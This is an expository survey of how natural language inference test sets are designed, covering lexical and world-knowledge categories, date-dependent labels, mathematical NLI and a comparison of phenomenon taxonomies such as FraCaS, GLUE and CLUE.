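This approach requires more annotation and a more complicated score. A model gives one answer at a time, so the test has to ask both whether the hypothesis must be true and whether a listener would conclude it. Kou and colleagues recommend reporting which reading a model chooses alongside its accuracy. The "ordinary" column should also give percentages where people are divided, because a single label for the pizza sentence would treat the answer of a 57% majority as the right one.

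## What knowledge of words and the world should be covered?

Inferring "Smith planted flowers" from "Smith planted roses" requires knowing that roses are flowers, which grammar alone doesn't provide. An inventory of such knowledge can begin with relations between words, since dictionaries and databases already record many of them.

### How word relations support or block an inference

The same relation can support an inference in one sentence and block it in another. The last column of the table gives the label when both sentences contain "not", as in "It is not a rose" and "It is not a flower".

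| Relation of the hypothesis word to the premise word | Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Label with both negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | It is a sofa | It is a couch | Entailment | Entailment |
| More general term | It is a rose | It is a flower | Entailment | Neutral |
| More specific term | It is a flower | It is a rose | Neutral | Entailment |
| Opposite, with a middle ground | The soup is hot | The soup is cold | Contradiction | Neutral |
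| Opposite, with no middle ground | The door is open | The door is shut | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Mutually exclusive kind | It is a dog | It is a cat | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Whole that contains the part | The hotel is in Paris | The hotel is in France | Entailment | Neutral |

Part-whole inferences are the least predictable because they depend on the verb. Somebody who dents a car's door has dented the car, but somebody who paints a house's door has not painted the house. Events have parts too. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) point out in *Local Textual Inference* that "Bill murdered John" entails "John died" because the death is part of the murder.

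Annotators can easily get the direction of a relation wrong. In the first RTE challenge, the premise that hippos often "come into conflict with people" was labeled as entailing that a hippopotamus attacks a human. Zaenen and colleagues count this as an error because an attack is only one kind of conflict.

### Giving word relations to a language model

If a model fails because it lacks these relations, supplying them should help. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez tested this with ConceptNet, a public network of everyday facts and word relations. Their program looks up the nouns, verbs and modifiers of both sentences and sorts the relations it finds into four groups:

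1. The hypothesis word is more general than the premise word or means the same, which they call compatible.
2. The two words are opposites or mutually exclusive, which they call incompatible.
3. The hypothesis word is more specific, which they also count as incompatible.
4. The hypothesis word has no known relation to anything in the premise.

The program also follows chains of relations, so it can link Stockholm to Europe through Sweden. It then runs the model four times, each time with the relations from one group, to get four labels. A decision tree learns from labelled examples how to combine these into a final label.

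The table shows the percentage correct before and after for three of the six small models tested. SICK consists of short sentences about everyday scenes, and SciTail is about school science.

| Model | SNLI | SICK | SciTail | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 63.1 → 74.7 | 80.5 → 86.2 | 66.4 → 78.0 | 76.2 → 81.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 73.6 → 78.9 | 85.5 → 89.2 | 79.1 → 83.6 | 88.1 → 88.4 (not significant) |
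| Phi-3 medium | 87.4 → 87.8 (not significant) | 74.0 → 81.6 | 76.3 → 80.4 | 87.5 → 88.3 (not significant) |

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from knowledge. The decision tree was trained on labelled pairs from each of these datasets, so it could also have learned to correct a model's biases, such as choosing "neutral" too often. On SICK, a simple majority vote among the four answers did about as well as the unaided model, or worse. On GLUE's diagnostic set, putting all the grouped relations into one prompt, without the tree, raised Llama 3.2 from 60.0% to 61.5% and Phi-3 medium from 76.8% to 77.4%.

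The relations can also be wrong. For a premise about a man in a long-sleeved white shirt, the program recorded that such a shirt "is a" T-shirt, which would support a false entailment. The grouping also assumes that specific terms entail general ones, but negation reverses this, as the table of word relations shows.

### Twenty types of common-sense knowledge

Word relations are only a small part of the knowledge readers use to understand a news story. Clark, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *On the Role of Lexical and World Knowledge in RTE3*, analysed 100 entailments from the third RTE challenge and found very few that needed only syntax, synonyms and more general terms. The largest category was general knowledge of how the world usually works, such as knowing that a bear must attack people before it can kill them.

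Other pairs depended on knowledge of familiar situations. Readers infer from "the O. J. Simpson murder trial" that Simpson was accused of murder, but the phrase alone could also describe the trial of someone accused of killing him. A mention of "Simpson's attorneys" elsewhere in the sentence suggests that he is alive and therefore the defendant.

*Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment* (LoBue and Yates, 2011) gives a more systematic list, based on the fifth challenge, RTE-5. LoBue and Yates took the 600 test pairs and removed those whose answer was "unknown", then those that a reader could settle mostly through grammar, coreference, synonyms and more general terms. This left 108 pairs.

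For each of these, one of the two researchers wrote out the steps from premise to hypothesis, which took more than three months in total. In one pair, a woman who has given birth to octuplets has four of them at home, "along with her six other children". The hypothesis is that she has 14 children, and the proof adds two pieces of knowledge:

1. Octuplets are eight children (a definition).
2. 8 + 6 = 14 (arithmetic).

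A system that simply added the numbers in the text would get ten. The proof also relies on the unstated assumption that all eight babies are still alive.

LoBue and Yates sorted the 221 statements of knowledge in the proofs into 20 categories. Five students without training in the field assigned the statements to these categories. The table gives the average share of the statements in each category and the students' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa.

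| Category | Example | Share | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Sydney is in Australia | 16.5% | 0.93 |
| Functionality (only one value is possible) | A person has only one father | 8.7% | 0.66 |
| Definitions | A seat holds one person | 7.8% | 0.63 |
| Preconditions | Naturalised citizens were born elsewhere | 7.1% | 0.78 |
| Support or opposition | People support what they found | 6.6% | 0.68 |
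| Arithmetic | 115 passengers and 6 crew are 121 people | 6.1% | 0.97 |
| Membership | A minister is part of the government | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| Cause and effect | Somebody welcomed into an organisation then belongs to it | 4.9% | 0.59 |
| Synecdoche (a part stands for the whole) | Russia's president represents Russia | 4.4% | 0.83 |
| Parts | Forests have trees | 4.0% | 0.88 |
| Prominent relationship | A painter linked to a painting probably painted it | 3.8% | 0.15 |
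| Accountability | A nation's military is responsible for its bombings | 3.3% | 0.80 |
| Omniscience | The text mentions everything relevant | 3.3% | 0.83 |
| Argument types | Those who adopt children are people | 3.1% | 0.18 |
| Simultaneous conditions | Employees receive a salary from their employer | 2.8% | 0.20 |
| Mutual exclusivity | Nobody usually works for the government and the media at once | 2.7% | 0.64 |
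| Probabilistic dependency | Several falling share prices together suggest a weak economy | 2.2% | 0.30 |
| Cultural knowledge | A half-hour drive is near | 2.1% | 0.27 |
| Public entities | Berlusconi is prime minister of Italy | 1.4% | 0.43 |
| Transitivity | If Putin supports a party that supports Medvedev, he supports Medvedev | 1.4% | 0.46 |

Functionality is less familiar than geography but essential for finding contradictions. A relation R is functional if R(x, y) and R(x, y′) imply that y = y′. For example, two sentences that name different men as Smith's father conflict only because nobody has two fathers. The students often confused this category with mutual exclusivity, and merging the two raised agreement to 0.78.

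Omniscience is the assumption that the premise leaves out nothing relevant, so it is not really knowledge of the world. One premise reports that a man named Fitzpatrick pleaded guilty to fraud and making a false report, and the official label for "Fitzpatrick is accused of robbery" was contradiction. That label is correct only if the premise lists every charge against him. A stricter annotator would choose neutral, so a dataset needs both a tag for omniscience and a guideline on how to label claims the premise doesn't mention.

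The 20 categories cover 215 of the 221 statements, or 97%, but this is partly because LoBue and Yates devised them from the same statements. A fairer test would apply the list to new pairs. The frequencies also depend on the proofs that one person wrote, and on a rule that statements such as "Canberra is part of Australia" count as geography, not parts. Because the study left out pairs labelled "unknown", it does not show what a reader needs to know to recognise that a text doesn't establish whether a statement is true or false.

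### Clark's examples from RTE-5

*What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (Clark, 2018), a working note written in 2010 and later made public, covers 19 RTE-5 pairs in detail. Peter Clark, who was also the first author of the RTE3 study, chose mostly pairs that his team's system got wrong or that needed world knowledge, so the note gives no frequencies. Its index lists 20 themes, from arithmetic and geography to metonymy (naming one thing to mean a related one) and familiar "scripts" for events.

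The examples show how many kinds of knowledge a single pair can require. One premise describes three bombings within a week. The first killed ten people south of Baghdad, the second killed "more than 30" in "the capital", and the third killed and wounded many in Abu Ghraib. The hypothesis is that three major bombings in Iraq killed more than 40 people. To reach it, a reader has to:

- understand that "more than 30" means more than 30 people
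- add 10 to "more than 30"
- work out that "the capital" is Baghdad
- know that all three places are in Iraq

If a system fails on this pair, nobody can tell which step went wrong. Separate items for the addition and the geography would help.

In another pair, the premise is that European politicians have voted to lower the maximum price of a text message sent from abroad to 11 cents, from an average of about 29. The hypothesis is that such a text costs 46 cents, which is the premise's figure for phone calls. Clark's system answered "yes" because every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. To reject the hypothesis, a system has to match each price to the right service and use the fact that a text cannot have two different prices at once, which is another example of functionality.

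Even a good dictionary can omit knowledge that an inference needs. In one example, the premise describes volunteers filling sandbags against a flood, and the hypothesis is that the Red River will overflow its banks. WordNet defines a flood as water overflowing onto land that is normally dry, and a bank as sloping land beside water. Clark notes that neither definition places the bank between the river and the dry land, so the obvious conclusion does not quite follow from them.

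### Quantity, space, cause and kinship

Zaenen and colleagues place time and space on the border between knowledge of language and knowledge of the world, since it is unclear whether knowing that Tuesday follows Monday is knowledge of English or of the calendar. They wanted datasets to include this knowledge either way. Quantity, cause and kinship are hard to classify for the same reason.

**Quantity.** Numbers can count things, put them in order or name them, as in "Player 37". Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) tag these uses separately in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, their analysis of Adversarial NLI. Numbers affect the label in 20% to 41% of the development items, depending on the round. In their example of counting, they infer that there are three monasteries on Mount Olympus from the statement that, besides A and B, C is one of them. The arithmetic is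 trivial, but the inference also assumes that the list is complete.

The wording around a number also matters. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese dataset about time, includes the sentence "I read a book for three hours" and acknowledges that it can mean exactly, about or at least three hours. "I read a book for four hours" therefore contradicts it if it means exactly three hours, but is neutral if it means at least three.

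**Space.** Something in a region is usually also in any larger region that contains it. For example, Clark and colleagues note that people who come from the high mountains of Nepal come from Nepal. The rule fails with superlatives, since Calgary is the largest city in Alberta but not in Canada. Clark and colleagues' data also required a rule about contact, because if a storm kills people in Saskatchewan, the storm must have been there.

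**Cause** covers what must happen before an event and what follows from it. "The bear killed the hiker" entails "The hiker died" because of what "kill" means, but concluding that the bear attacked the hiker requires knowing about bears. Neither inference works in reverse, since a hiker can die in other ways or survive an attack. A dataset should test both directions and include pairs in which one event merely follows another, so that a system cannot succeed by treating every sequence as cause and effect.

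**Kinship** has rules that a program can combine to produce many items. A parent's parent is a grandparent, and if Ann is Ben's aunt, Ben is her nephew. But everyday terms are looser than such rules. For example, Williams, Thrush and Kiela infer that an aunt is a parent's sibling, which isn't true of aunts by marriage.

### When the correct label changes with the year

Reasoning about dates and ages combines arithmetic with knowledge of the current year, which no text can keep up to date. Williams and colleagues discuss an item that a crowdworker wrote in 2019. The premise describes *Toolbox Murders* as a 2004 horror film and a remake of a 1978 film with the same title. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old."

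The title refers to two films, so it can have two ages. A reader has to subtract each release date from the current year:

| Year in which somebody reads the item | Age of the 1978 film | Age of the 2004 film | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40 | 14 | Contradiction |
| 2019 | 41 | 15 | Entailment |
| 2026 | 48 | 22 | Contradiction |

The official label is entailment. The model that the crowdworker was trying to fool answered "contradiction", which was wrong in 2019 but is right in 2026, so a model that uses the current date will now be marked wrong.

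Knowing the year may not be enough to label such an item. Williams and colleagues found that the label for "Henry V is 7 years old this year", about a 2012 television film, also depends on the month the film was first broadcast and on exactly when someone wrote the hypothesis.

Language models add a further complication, because the year their output implies depends on how it is measured. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the year directly and also gave them openings such as "In 2022 there" to see whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or a present or future form. Specifying a different year in the prompt changed the models' direct answer 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their tense only 1.7% of the time.

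Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test NLI, but their results suggest that designers should state the date rather than let the model assume one. Adding "The year is 2019" to the film premise makes the label entailment, if ages count whole calendar years. A second version with "The year is 2026" should be a contradiction, and a model that gives both versions the same label is not doing the subtraction. Facts about office-holders need dates too. Berlusconi was prime minister of Italy when the organisers built RTE-5 in 2009, but he left office in 2011.

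Many everyday statements stop being true much sooner. *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024) introduced a dataset that pairs a tweet with a later statement. The task is to predict how the later statement changes the length of time for which the tweet holds. For example, "I'm waiting for my train" would normally stop being true within minutes, but "It's running two hours late" means it will hold for longer. This resembles defeasible NLI, except that the new information changes how long a statement is true rather than how likely it is to be true.

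### Mathematics as a specialist domain

In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the exact definitions of mathematical terms make mathematical writing ideal for NLI. They used 31 sentences from research abstracts in category theory, which studies mathematical structures and the maps between them. Three team members each wrote an entailed, a contradictory and a neutral hypothesis for every sentence, making 279 pairs.

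A reader is meant to be able to judge the dataset's pairs without understanding the technical terms. For example, "The problem of relating a factorization system to a pointed endofunctor is considered" contradicts the statement that the problem "is not discussed", and a reader can see this without knowing what a pointed endofunctor is. The dataset therefore mainly tests ordinary inference with unfamiliar vocabulary, and only occasionally tests mathematical knowledge.

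Ten language models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 71% (Llama 2) and 91% (Claude 3). Eight of them found more than 90% of the contradictions, but none recognised more than 85% of the neutral pairs, and Llama 3 recognised only 48%. Some errors came from models ignoring a restriction. For example, if a structure is known to have a property "in the nilpotent case", the statement that it is not known to have the property in general is neutral, but models tended to call it a contradiction.

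Models also failed some checks that require no mathematics. When de Paiva and colleagues swapped the sentences of contradictory pairs, the models' label changed in about a tenth of cases, although contradiction is symmetric. In 3 of 2,312 trials, a model did not label a sentence as entailing itself. Today's models are much stronger, but these checks are still useful because they do not need an expert to supply the answers.

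Technical knowledge was hard to exclude. The phrase "skew monoidal category" has the same form as "clever spy", but a skew monoidal category is not a monoidal category, even though every clever spy is a spy. De Paiva and colleagues note that mathematicians can name things as they please.

### Can anyone list what readers know?

An obvious objection to including knowledge in an inventory is that the list would never end. LoBue and Yates found four statements hard to put in any category, including that motorcycle manufacturers often sponsor racing teams. Nobody would have thought to list that fact in advance. LoBue and Yates expected more data to produce more such cases and more categories.

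Leaving knowledge out is not practical. Even Zaenen and colleagues considered it pointless to exclude stable, widely known facts, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq. They asked instead for a clearer definition of which knowledge counts. The first RTE challenge had no such definition, and its labels were inconsistent. Annotators could use the knowledge that BSE stands for a cattle disease, but apparently not that "Teen Spirit" is short for the title of a Nirvana song.

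It is better to list types of knowledge than individual facts. A new fact about a town's location needs no new category, and 20 categories covered nearly everything in the RTE-5 proofs. GLUE's diagnostic set also tags items for knowledge, but with much broader categories.

A dataset that includes every type of knowledge on a list may still cover some types more thoroughly than others. Arithmetic, the calendar and basic kinship follow a small number of rules, so a designer can vary the numbers or names to test whether a system has learned the rules. Cause and effect has no such rules, so 50 correct answers about what happens when a river floods would be little evidence that a system can answer questions about what happens when a bank fails. A test can only sample open-ended types like this, and its designer should specify what it samples from, such as facts that most adults know or facts in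 a particular encyclopedia on a particular date.

Two tags per item, one for topic and one for form of reasoning, would also work better than one. LoBue and Yates's categories mix topics, such as geography, with forms of reasoning, such as transitivity, and they suspected that unclear instructions about choosing between the two had lowered agreement. "Canberra is part of Australia" could have both tags. Storing the missing fact with each item, as LoBue and Yates's proofs do, would also help designers produce the paired versions suggested earlier, with and without the fact as a premise.

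## Why do the existing lists of phenomena differ?

Ellipsis, in which a speaker leaves words out, is a main category in FraCaS and a subcategory in GLUE's diagnostic set, but it is not among the nine categories of the Chinese benchmark *CLUE* (2020). Much of this disagreement arises because researchers make their lists in different ways. Some break real items into inference steps and name each step, some start from what linguists study and write items to match, and others sort the mistakes that models make.

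### Taking real items apart

Bentivogli, Cabrio and colleagues (2010), in *Building Textual Entailment Specialized Data Sets*, took 90 pairs from the fifth RTE challenge, 30 with each label. For each phenomenon that mattered in a pair, they wrote a new hypothesis that changed only that one thing. One premise calls Doris Lessing "recipient of the 2007 Nobel Prize in Literature", and the hypothesis is that she won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2007. They found four phenomena:

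| Phenomenon | Change |
|---|---|
| Argument realisation (the same information in another grammatical position) | "the 2007 Nobel Prize" becomes "the Nobel Prize in 2007" |
| Apposition (a noun phrase that describes the one beside it) | "Doris Lessing, recipient of" becomes "Doris Lessing is the recipient of" |
| Verbalisation (a verb in place of a noun) | "is the recipient of" becomes "received" |
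| Synonymy | "received" becomes "won" |

Each change makes a small NLI item with its own label, and all four here are entailments. In a contradictory pair, the method identifies the change that causes the conflict. For example, a premise about Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderón, contradicts the hypothesis that he is the outgoing president. The steps for apposition and word order are entailments, and only the change from "new" to "outgoing" produces a contradiction.

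The 90 pairs produced 206 steps by the paper's count, although the version that FBK's *TE Specialized Data Sets* page offers for download has 203. Bentivogli and colleagues sorted them into 36 phenomena and five broad categories:

| Broad category | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 32 | Synonyms, acronyms, geographical knowledge |
| Lexical-syntactic | 18 | Verbalisation, paraphrase |
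| Syntactic | 44 | Apposition, passives, negation |
| Discourse | 44 | Coreference, ellipsis |
| Reasoning | 67 | Quantities, part-whole relations, background knowledge |

Two annotators with training in linguistics marked exactly the same phenomena in 64.4% of the pairs. To give credit for partial agreement, Bentivogli and colleagues used the Dice coefficient, 2C/(A + B), where A and B are the numbers of phenomena each annotator marked and C is the number they had in common. If one annotator marks apposition and synonymy, and the other marks those two and coreference, the coefficient is 0.8. The average over the sample was 0.78.

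That is fairly good agreement about which phenomena are present, but the grouping is less convincing. Apposition appears under three of the five broad categories. For example, the step from "Tuareg rebels of the Movement of Niger People for Justice (MNJ)" to "MNJ is a group of rebels" counts as syntactic, while the step from "Ernesto, now a tropical storm" to "Ernesto is the name given to a tropical storm" counts as reasoning. Verbalisation is lexical-syntactic in the list but lexical in the analysis of the Lessing pair. The largest entry, with 40 steps, is "common background/general inferences", which covers much of the knowledge that LoBue and Yates later divided into 20 types.

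The method also produces few items with a negative answer. About 77% of the steps were entailments, including every step in the lexical-syntactic category. In 19 of the 30 neutral pairs, the annotators found no phenomenon because the hypothesis added information unrelated to the premise. Bentivogli and colleagues tried to create more negative items by making valid steps invalid, for example by changing "Mangroves are a kind of tree" to "Trees are a kind of mangrove". This was slow, and annotators agreed poorly.

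### From separate steps to a complete path

Most of these steps start from the original premise, so they don't have to form a complete argument. Przepiórkowski and colleagues, by contrast, required a full path from premise to hypothesis. When they published in 2015, they had broken more than 120 entailments from a Polish translation of data from the third RTE challenge into almost 800 steps.

One premise first introduces the Kinston Indians as a minor league baseball team. It then reports that "the team", an affiliate of the Cleveland Indians, plays in the Carolina League. The hypothesis is that the Kinston Indians participate in that league. The path has five steps:

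1. Replace "The team" with "The Kinston Indians", because both refer to the same thing.
2. Drop the first sentence.
3. Drop the description of the team as an affiliate.
4. Change "The Kinston Indians plays" to "Kinston Indians play".
5. Replace "play" with "participate", which follows from the meaning of the words.

The order matters, because without the first sentence a reader can no longer tell which team "the team" is.

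Each rule also specifies the contexts where it works. Dropping "In 1927" from "In 1927 Lamb wrote a biography" is safe, but in a negative sentence only adding it is safe. If Lamb didn't write a biography, he didn't write one in 1927. Rules are graded as "strong" if they cover entailments and presuppositions, and "defeasible" if they cover inferences that a speaker can take back. Przepiórkowski and colleagues had to add a third grade, "wishful thinking fallacies", for steps that were needed to reach the official label but that hardly anyone would defend.

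Entailments in the later study needed more than six steps on average, compared with about three in the earlier study. The studies used pairs from different challenges, but they also counted steps differently. Only one scheme counts dropping a sentence as a step. The number of phenomena found in a text therefore depends partly on what the researcher regards as a single step.

Przepiórkowski and colleagues criticised the earlier list for not explaining why it classed geographical knowledge as lexical but part-whole relations as reasoning. They mainly divide inference steps by whether the reader needs only the phrase itself, another part of the text, or outside circumstances such as the date of publication. In 2015, for instance, a reader could infer "John Coltrane died almost 50 years ago" from "John Coltrane died in 1967". But they doubted there was a "single most natural way" to organise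 the rules, and suggested choosing groups that help to diagnose systems. On this view, coreference and ellipsis belong together because a system that fails on both probably handles connected text badly.

### Starting from linguistics

Wang and colleagues chose the phenomena for GLUE's diagnostic set before they had any examples, using FraCaS as a rough guide. They then searched news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers for sentences that were easy to turn into examples. They edited each sentence as little as possible, so that the premise and hypothesis would share most of their words whatever the label. Labelling every pair in both directions gave about 1,100 examples.

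| Broad category | Examples with this tag | Finer tags | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics | 368 | 7 | Word meaning, such as "dog" and "animal" |
| Predicate-argument structure | 424 | 12 | How the parts of a sentence fit together, such as passives and pronouns |
| Logic | 364 | 12 | Negation, conditionals, monotonicity, numbers, time |
| Knowledge | 284 | 2 | World knowledge and common sense |

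They also checked the diagnostic examples for annotation artifacts, accidental clues that let a model guess the label. Two simple classifiers, one trained on only the hypotheses in SNLI and the other on only those in MultiNLI, labeled 32.7% and 36.4% of the examples correctly, close to the rate expected from guessing among three labels.

Since 42% of the examples are entailments, a program that always gives that answer would get 42% right. Wang and colleagues therefore report a correlation, R₃, instead of accuracy. Let s be the number of examples and c the number the model gets right. For each label k, let tₖ be the number of examples that have the label and pₖ the number to which the model gives it. Then:

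R₃ = (c·s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²))

The subtraction in the numerator removes the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 examples right and uses the labels in the correct proportions (42, 35 and 23). Its score is (6,000 − 3,518)/(10,000 − 3,518), or about 0.38. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 0. Six language researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of the set, while the best system in the 2018 paper scored 0.28 on the whole set. Models have improved since then, and Phi-3 medium, for example, got about 77% of the examples right in tests by Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez.

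Wang and colleagues warn against comparing one model's scores on different categories. One of their systems scored 0.85 on universal quantifiers and −0.03 on downward monotonicity, but the high score does not show that it understood "all", because they found that detecting the word was often enough to get those examples right. Comparing several models on the same category is safer. They also say that the set is a tool for analysing errors, not a benchmark, and that its scores do not predict how well a model will do in an application.

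A list made this way reflects what linguists find interesting, whereas a list made from real items reflects what happened to be in the text. The difference is clearest for negation. Bentivogli and colleagues found one instance in 206 steps, while the linguists who wrote CLUE's diagnostic set devoted 102 of its 514 items to negation or double negation. An inventory based only on the news pairs would barely mention negation, and one based only on CLUE would not show how rarely the label in a news pair depends on it.

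### Sorting what models get wrong

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, made a list from models' mistakes, with a language model doing the sorting:

1. The model reads a wrong answer together with the question, the reference answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models where available.
2. It lists what a correct solution requires, finds the first major error and gives that error a short name.
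3. It groups the names into categories and revises these as it reads more names.
4. It assigns every error to a category.

One list has 17 categories, drawn from about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets, including tests of medicine, coding and the use of tables. The most common categories were logical reasoning errors, omissions of elements that the question required, and computation errors.

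These categories describe how models fail, not features of language. Mistakes with "every", "if" and "faster than" could all be classed as "Logical Reasoning Error", while "Inappropriate Refusal" doesn't correspond to anything in a sentence. An error list also depends on the models and datasets used to build it, so it omits any phenomenon that every model handles correctly or that no dataset tests.

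Such a list can show why a model failed an item, which a tag on the item cannot. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues point out that a model may fail a question about differential equations because it misread the question or made an arithmetic error. In NLI, a model may similarly miss an item tagged "negation" because it got the meaning of a noun wrong. But the method requires output that shows how the model reached its answer, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues avoided tasks where the output is only a label. To use it on NLI, a researcher would have to make the models write out their reasoning.

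### Five lists side by side

AL Jallad and colleagues' 2025 survey compared FraCaS, the list by Bentivogli and colleagues, and the diagnostic sets of GLUE, CLUE and the Arabic benchmark ALUE. It found no shared names for categories at any level and no agreed set of phenomena that a diagnostic set should cover. The last column of the table shows the sum of the survey's category counts divided by the number of items, except for CLUE, where the counts come from the benchmark itself.

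| List | Items | Broad categories | Broad categories per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS | 346 problems | 9 | 1 |
| Bentivogli and colleagues | 90 pairs, split into 206 steps | 5 | 1 per step |
| GLUE | 1,104 examples | 4 | 1.3 |
| CLUE | 514 pairs | 9 | 1 |
| ALUE | 1,147 pairs | 5 | 1.5 |

FraCaS and CLUE both have nine broad categories, but they share only two headings, anaphora and comparatives. CLUE has categories for monotonicity, negation and common sense. FraCaS covers monotonicity in its section on quantifiers and has no section for negation or common sense.

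The survey is useful, but some of its details are wrong. Its table lists 50 CLUE items on ellipsis, 24 on adjectives, 60 on comparatives, 78 on temporal matters and 54 on verbs. In *CLUE*, those are the numbers for comparatives, double negation, monotonicity, negation and the time of events, respectively, and there are no separate categories for ellipsis or adjectives. AL Jallad and colleagues also write that all the diagnostic sets include monotonicity and quantifiers, but the list by Bentivogli and colleagues has neither. Its nearest entry is reasoning about quantities, such as numbers.

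Their definition of monotonicity is a more serious problem, because it equates downward monotonicity with deduction and upward monotonicity with induction. Their upward example, the step from "I have a cat" to "I have a pet", is a deduction, because anyone who has a pet cat has a pet. Upward and downward steps are both deductive, because a true premise guarantees the conclusion.

AL Jallad and colleagues also illustrate non-monotone inference with "I have a cat" and "I have a rabbit", but these two sentences are only compatible. Wang and colleagues use a better example, "exactly one". Somebody with exactly one pet squirrel may also have a dog, so it doesn't follow that they have exactly one pet. The squirrel may be unhappy, so it doesn't follow that they have exactly one happy pet squirrel. The direction of entailment is easy to confuse, and in the same passage Wang and colleagues write that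 "pet" entails "pet squirrel", when in fact "pet squirrel" entails "pet".

*Decomposing Semantic Inferences* (Cabrio and Magnini, 2014) avoids confusing monotonicity with deduction and induction by analysing each pair twice. The first analysis covers how strongly the premise supports the hypothesis, which is where deduction and induction belong. The second covers the linguistic devices involved, including monotonicity. Annotators using a standard list that mixed the two would be unable to record that an upward monotone inference is certain.

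### One item under four schemes

Consider the premise "Jones interviewed every delegate, and Smith did too" and the hypothesis "Smith interviewed every Irish delegate". The label is entailment, and a reader needs three things to reach it:

- "Did too" stands for "interviewed every delegate".
- After "every", a more specific phrase can replace a general one.
- An Irish delegate is a delegate. (This is not true of every adjective, since a fake delegate is not one.)

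The table shows where each scheme's definitions would put these.

| What the reader needs | FraCaS | Bentivogli and colleagues | GLUE | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis | Main category | Discourse, or sometimes reasoning | Predicate-argument structure | No category |
| Quantifier | Main category | No clear category | Logic, as "downward monotone" | Monotonicity |
| Adjective | Main category | Syntactic or reasoning, as "modifier" | Predicate-argument structure, as "intersectivity" | No separate category |

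In FraCaS, the whole item would have to go in one section, and either ellipsis or quantifiers would be reasonable. CLUE would probably put it under monotonicity, where a similar item changes "some students" to "some female students". Bentivogli and colleagues would split it into separate items. Under GLUE's scheme, it would have at least three tags in two broad categories.

If a model gets the item wrong, its score might therefore fall for ellipsis on one test, for monotonicity on another, and for both logic and predicate-argument structure on a third. Two papers could then attribute the same mistake by the same model to weaknesses on different phenomena.

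Quantifiers are especially hard to compare because GLUE divides them by the type of inference. Swapping one quantifier for another, such as "most" for "many", falls under lexical semantics. Inferring "my parakeet" from "all parakeets" has its own tag, "universal", under logic. Changing the noun phrase after the quantifier, as in the item above, falls under monotonicity. FraCaS puts all of these in one section, so its score for quantifiers has no single counterpart in GLUE.

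### Present in the sentence or needed for the label

The premise about Jones and Smith also entails "Jones interviewed every delegate", which a reader can infer without resolving the premise's ellipsis. Annotators who tag every phenomenon present would mark ellipsis in both items, while those who tag only the phenomena needed for the inference would mark it only in the item about Smith.

The presence of a phenomenon is easy to record, because a program can search for words like "not" and "every". Deciding whether an inference needs the phenomenon usually takes human judgement, but a simple test is to change the phenomenon and see whether the label changes. If "and Smith did too" becomes "but Smith didn't", the label of the hypothesis about Smith changes from entailment to neutral, since Smith may have interviewed only the Irish delegates. The label of the hypothesis about Jones stays the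 same. The test can miss cases where two changes cancel out or where a different phenomenon produces the same label, so it works better as a check on annotators than as a replacement for them.

GLUE mostly tags an item with the phenomena a reader must understand to judge the inference. In the copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, one item goes from considering "all words" to considering "all context words". It is tagged with intersectivity and downward monotonicity, but not with "quantifiers", because "all" appears in both sentences and doesn't change. An item that goes from "most of the graduates" to "some of the graduates" does have the "quantifiers" tag.

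Conditionals are harder to judge. In one item, "And if both apply, they are essentially impossible" contradicts the same sentence with "possible" in place of "impossible", and the item has a tag for conditionals. Another item has an "if" clause in both sentences and changes "would be expected" to "would not be unexpected". It has tags for negation but not for conditionals. This looks inconsistent, but the reason may be that only the first item depends on how we understand "if". In classical logic, "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" are both true when A is false, so they don't contradict each other. The double negation in the second item means the same with or without a condition.

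For Adversarial NLI, Williams and colleagues also tagged only the aspects of inference "responsible for the gold classification labels", rather than everything in the text. This is the better basis for measuring coverage, because a dataset can contain thousands of sentences with "not" but very few items in which a reader who missed the word would get the label wrong. Counts of how often a phenomenon appears are useful for finding candidates, but they are not comparable with counts of how often the label depends on it.

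### How many tags, how many levels and whose theory?

Giving each item one tag makes the results easy to add up but hides whatever else the item requires. Several tags describe the item better, but they do not show which step caused a failure. If a model fails on "Smith interviewed every Irish delegate", which has three tags, its score drops for all three. The single-step items of Bentivogli and colleagues solve this, but they take about 15 minutes of expert work for each original pair. They also do not test whether a model can combine the steps, so a dataset should keep the original item as well.

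Finer categories give a more precise diagnosis but leave fewer items behind each score. Nine of the 36 phenomena found by Bentivogli and colleagues, who introduced broad categories largely to make groups big enough for training and testing, occurred only once. But a broad category can combine abilities that have little in common. GLUE's predicate-argument structure category, for example, includes both understanding passives and working out what a pronoun refers to, and a model could be excellent at one and poor at the other. Datasets could support both levels of detail by storing the fine tags and combining them only when there are too few items.

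Theory affects the lists too. FraCaS came from a project in formal semantics, and the rules of Przepiórkowski and colleagues assume a particular way of representing a sentence's grammatical structure. Wang and colleagues state that their categories do not follow any particular linguistic theory. This makes the tags easier for other researchers to accept, but theoretical questions remain. In their set, "Most of the graduates of my program have moved on" and the same sentence with "all" are labelled as contradictory in both directions, which treats "not all" as part of what "most" means. But the step from "some" to "most" is labelled neutral, which does not treat "not most" as part of what "some" means. A linguist might defend that difference, but would need a theory of which implicatures count.

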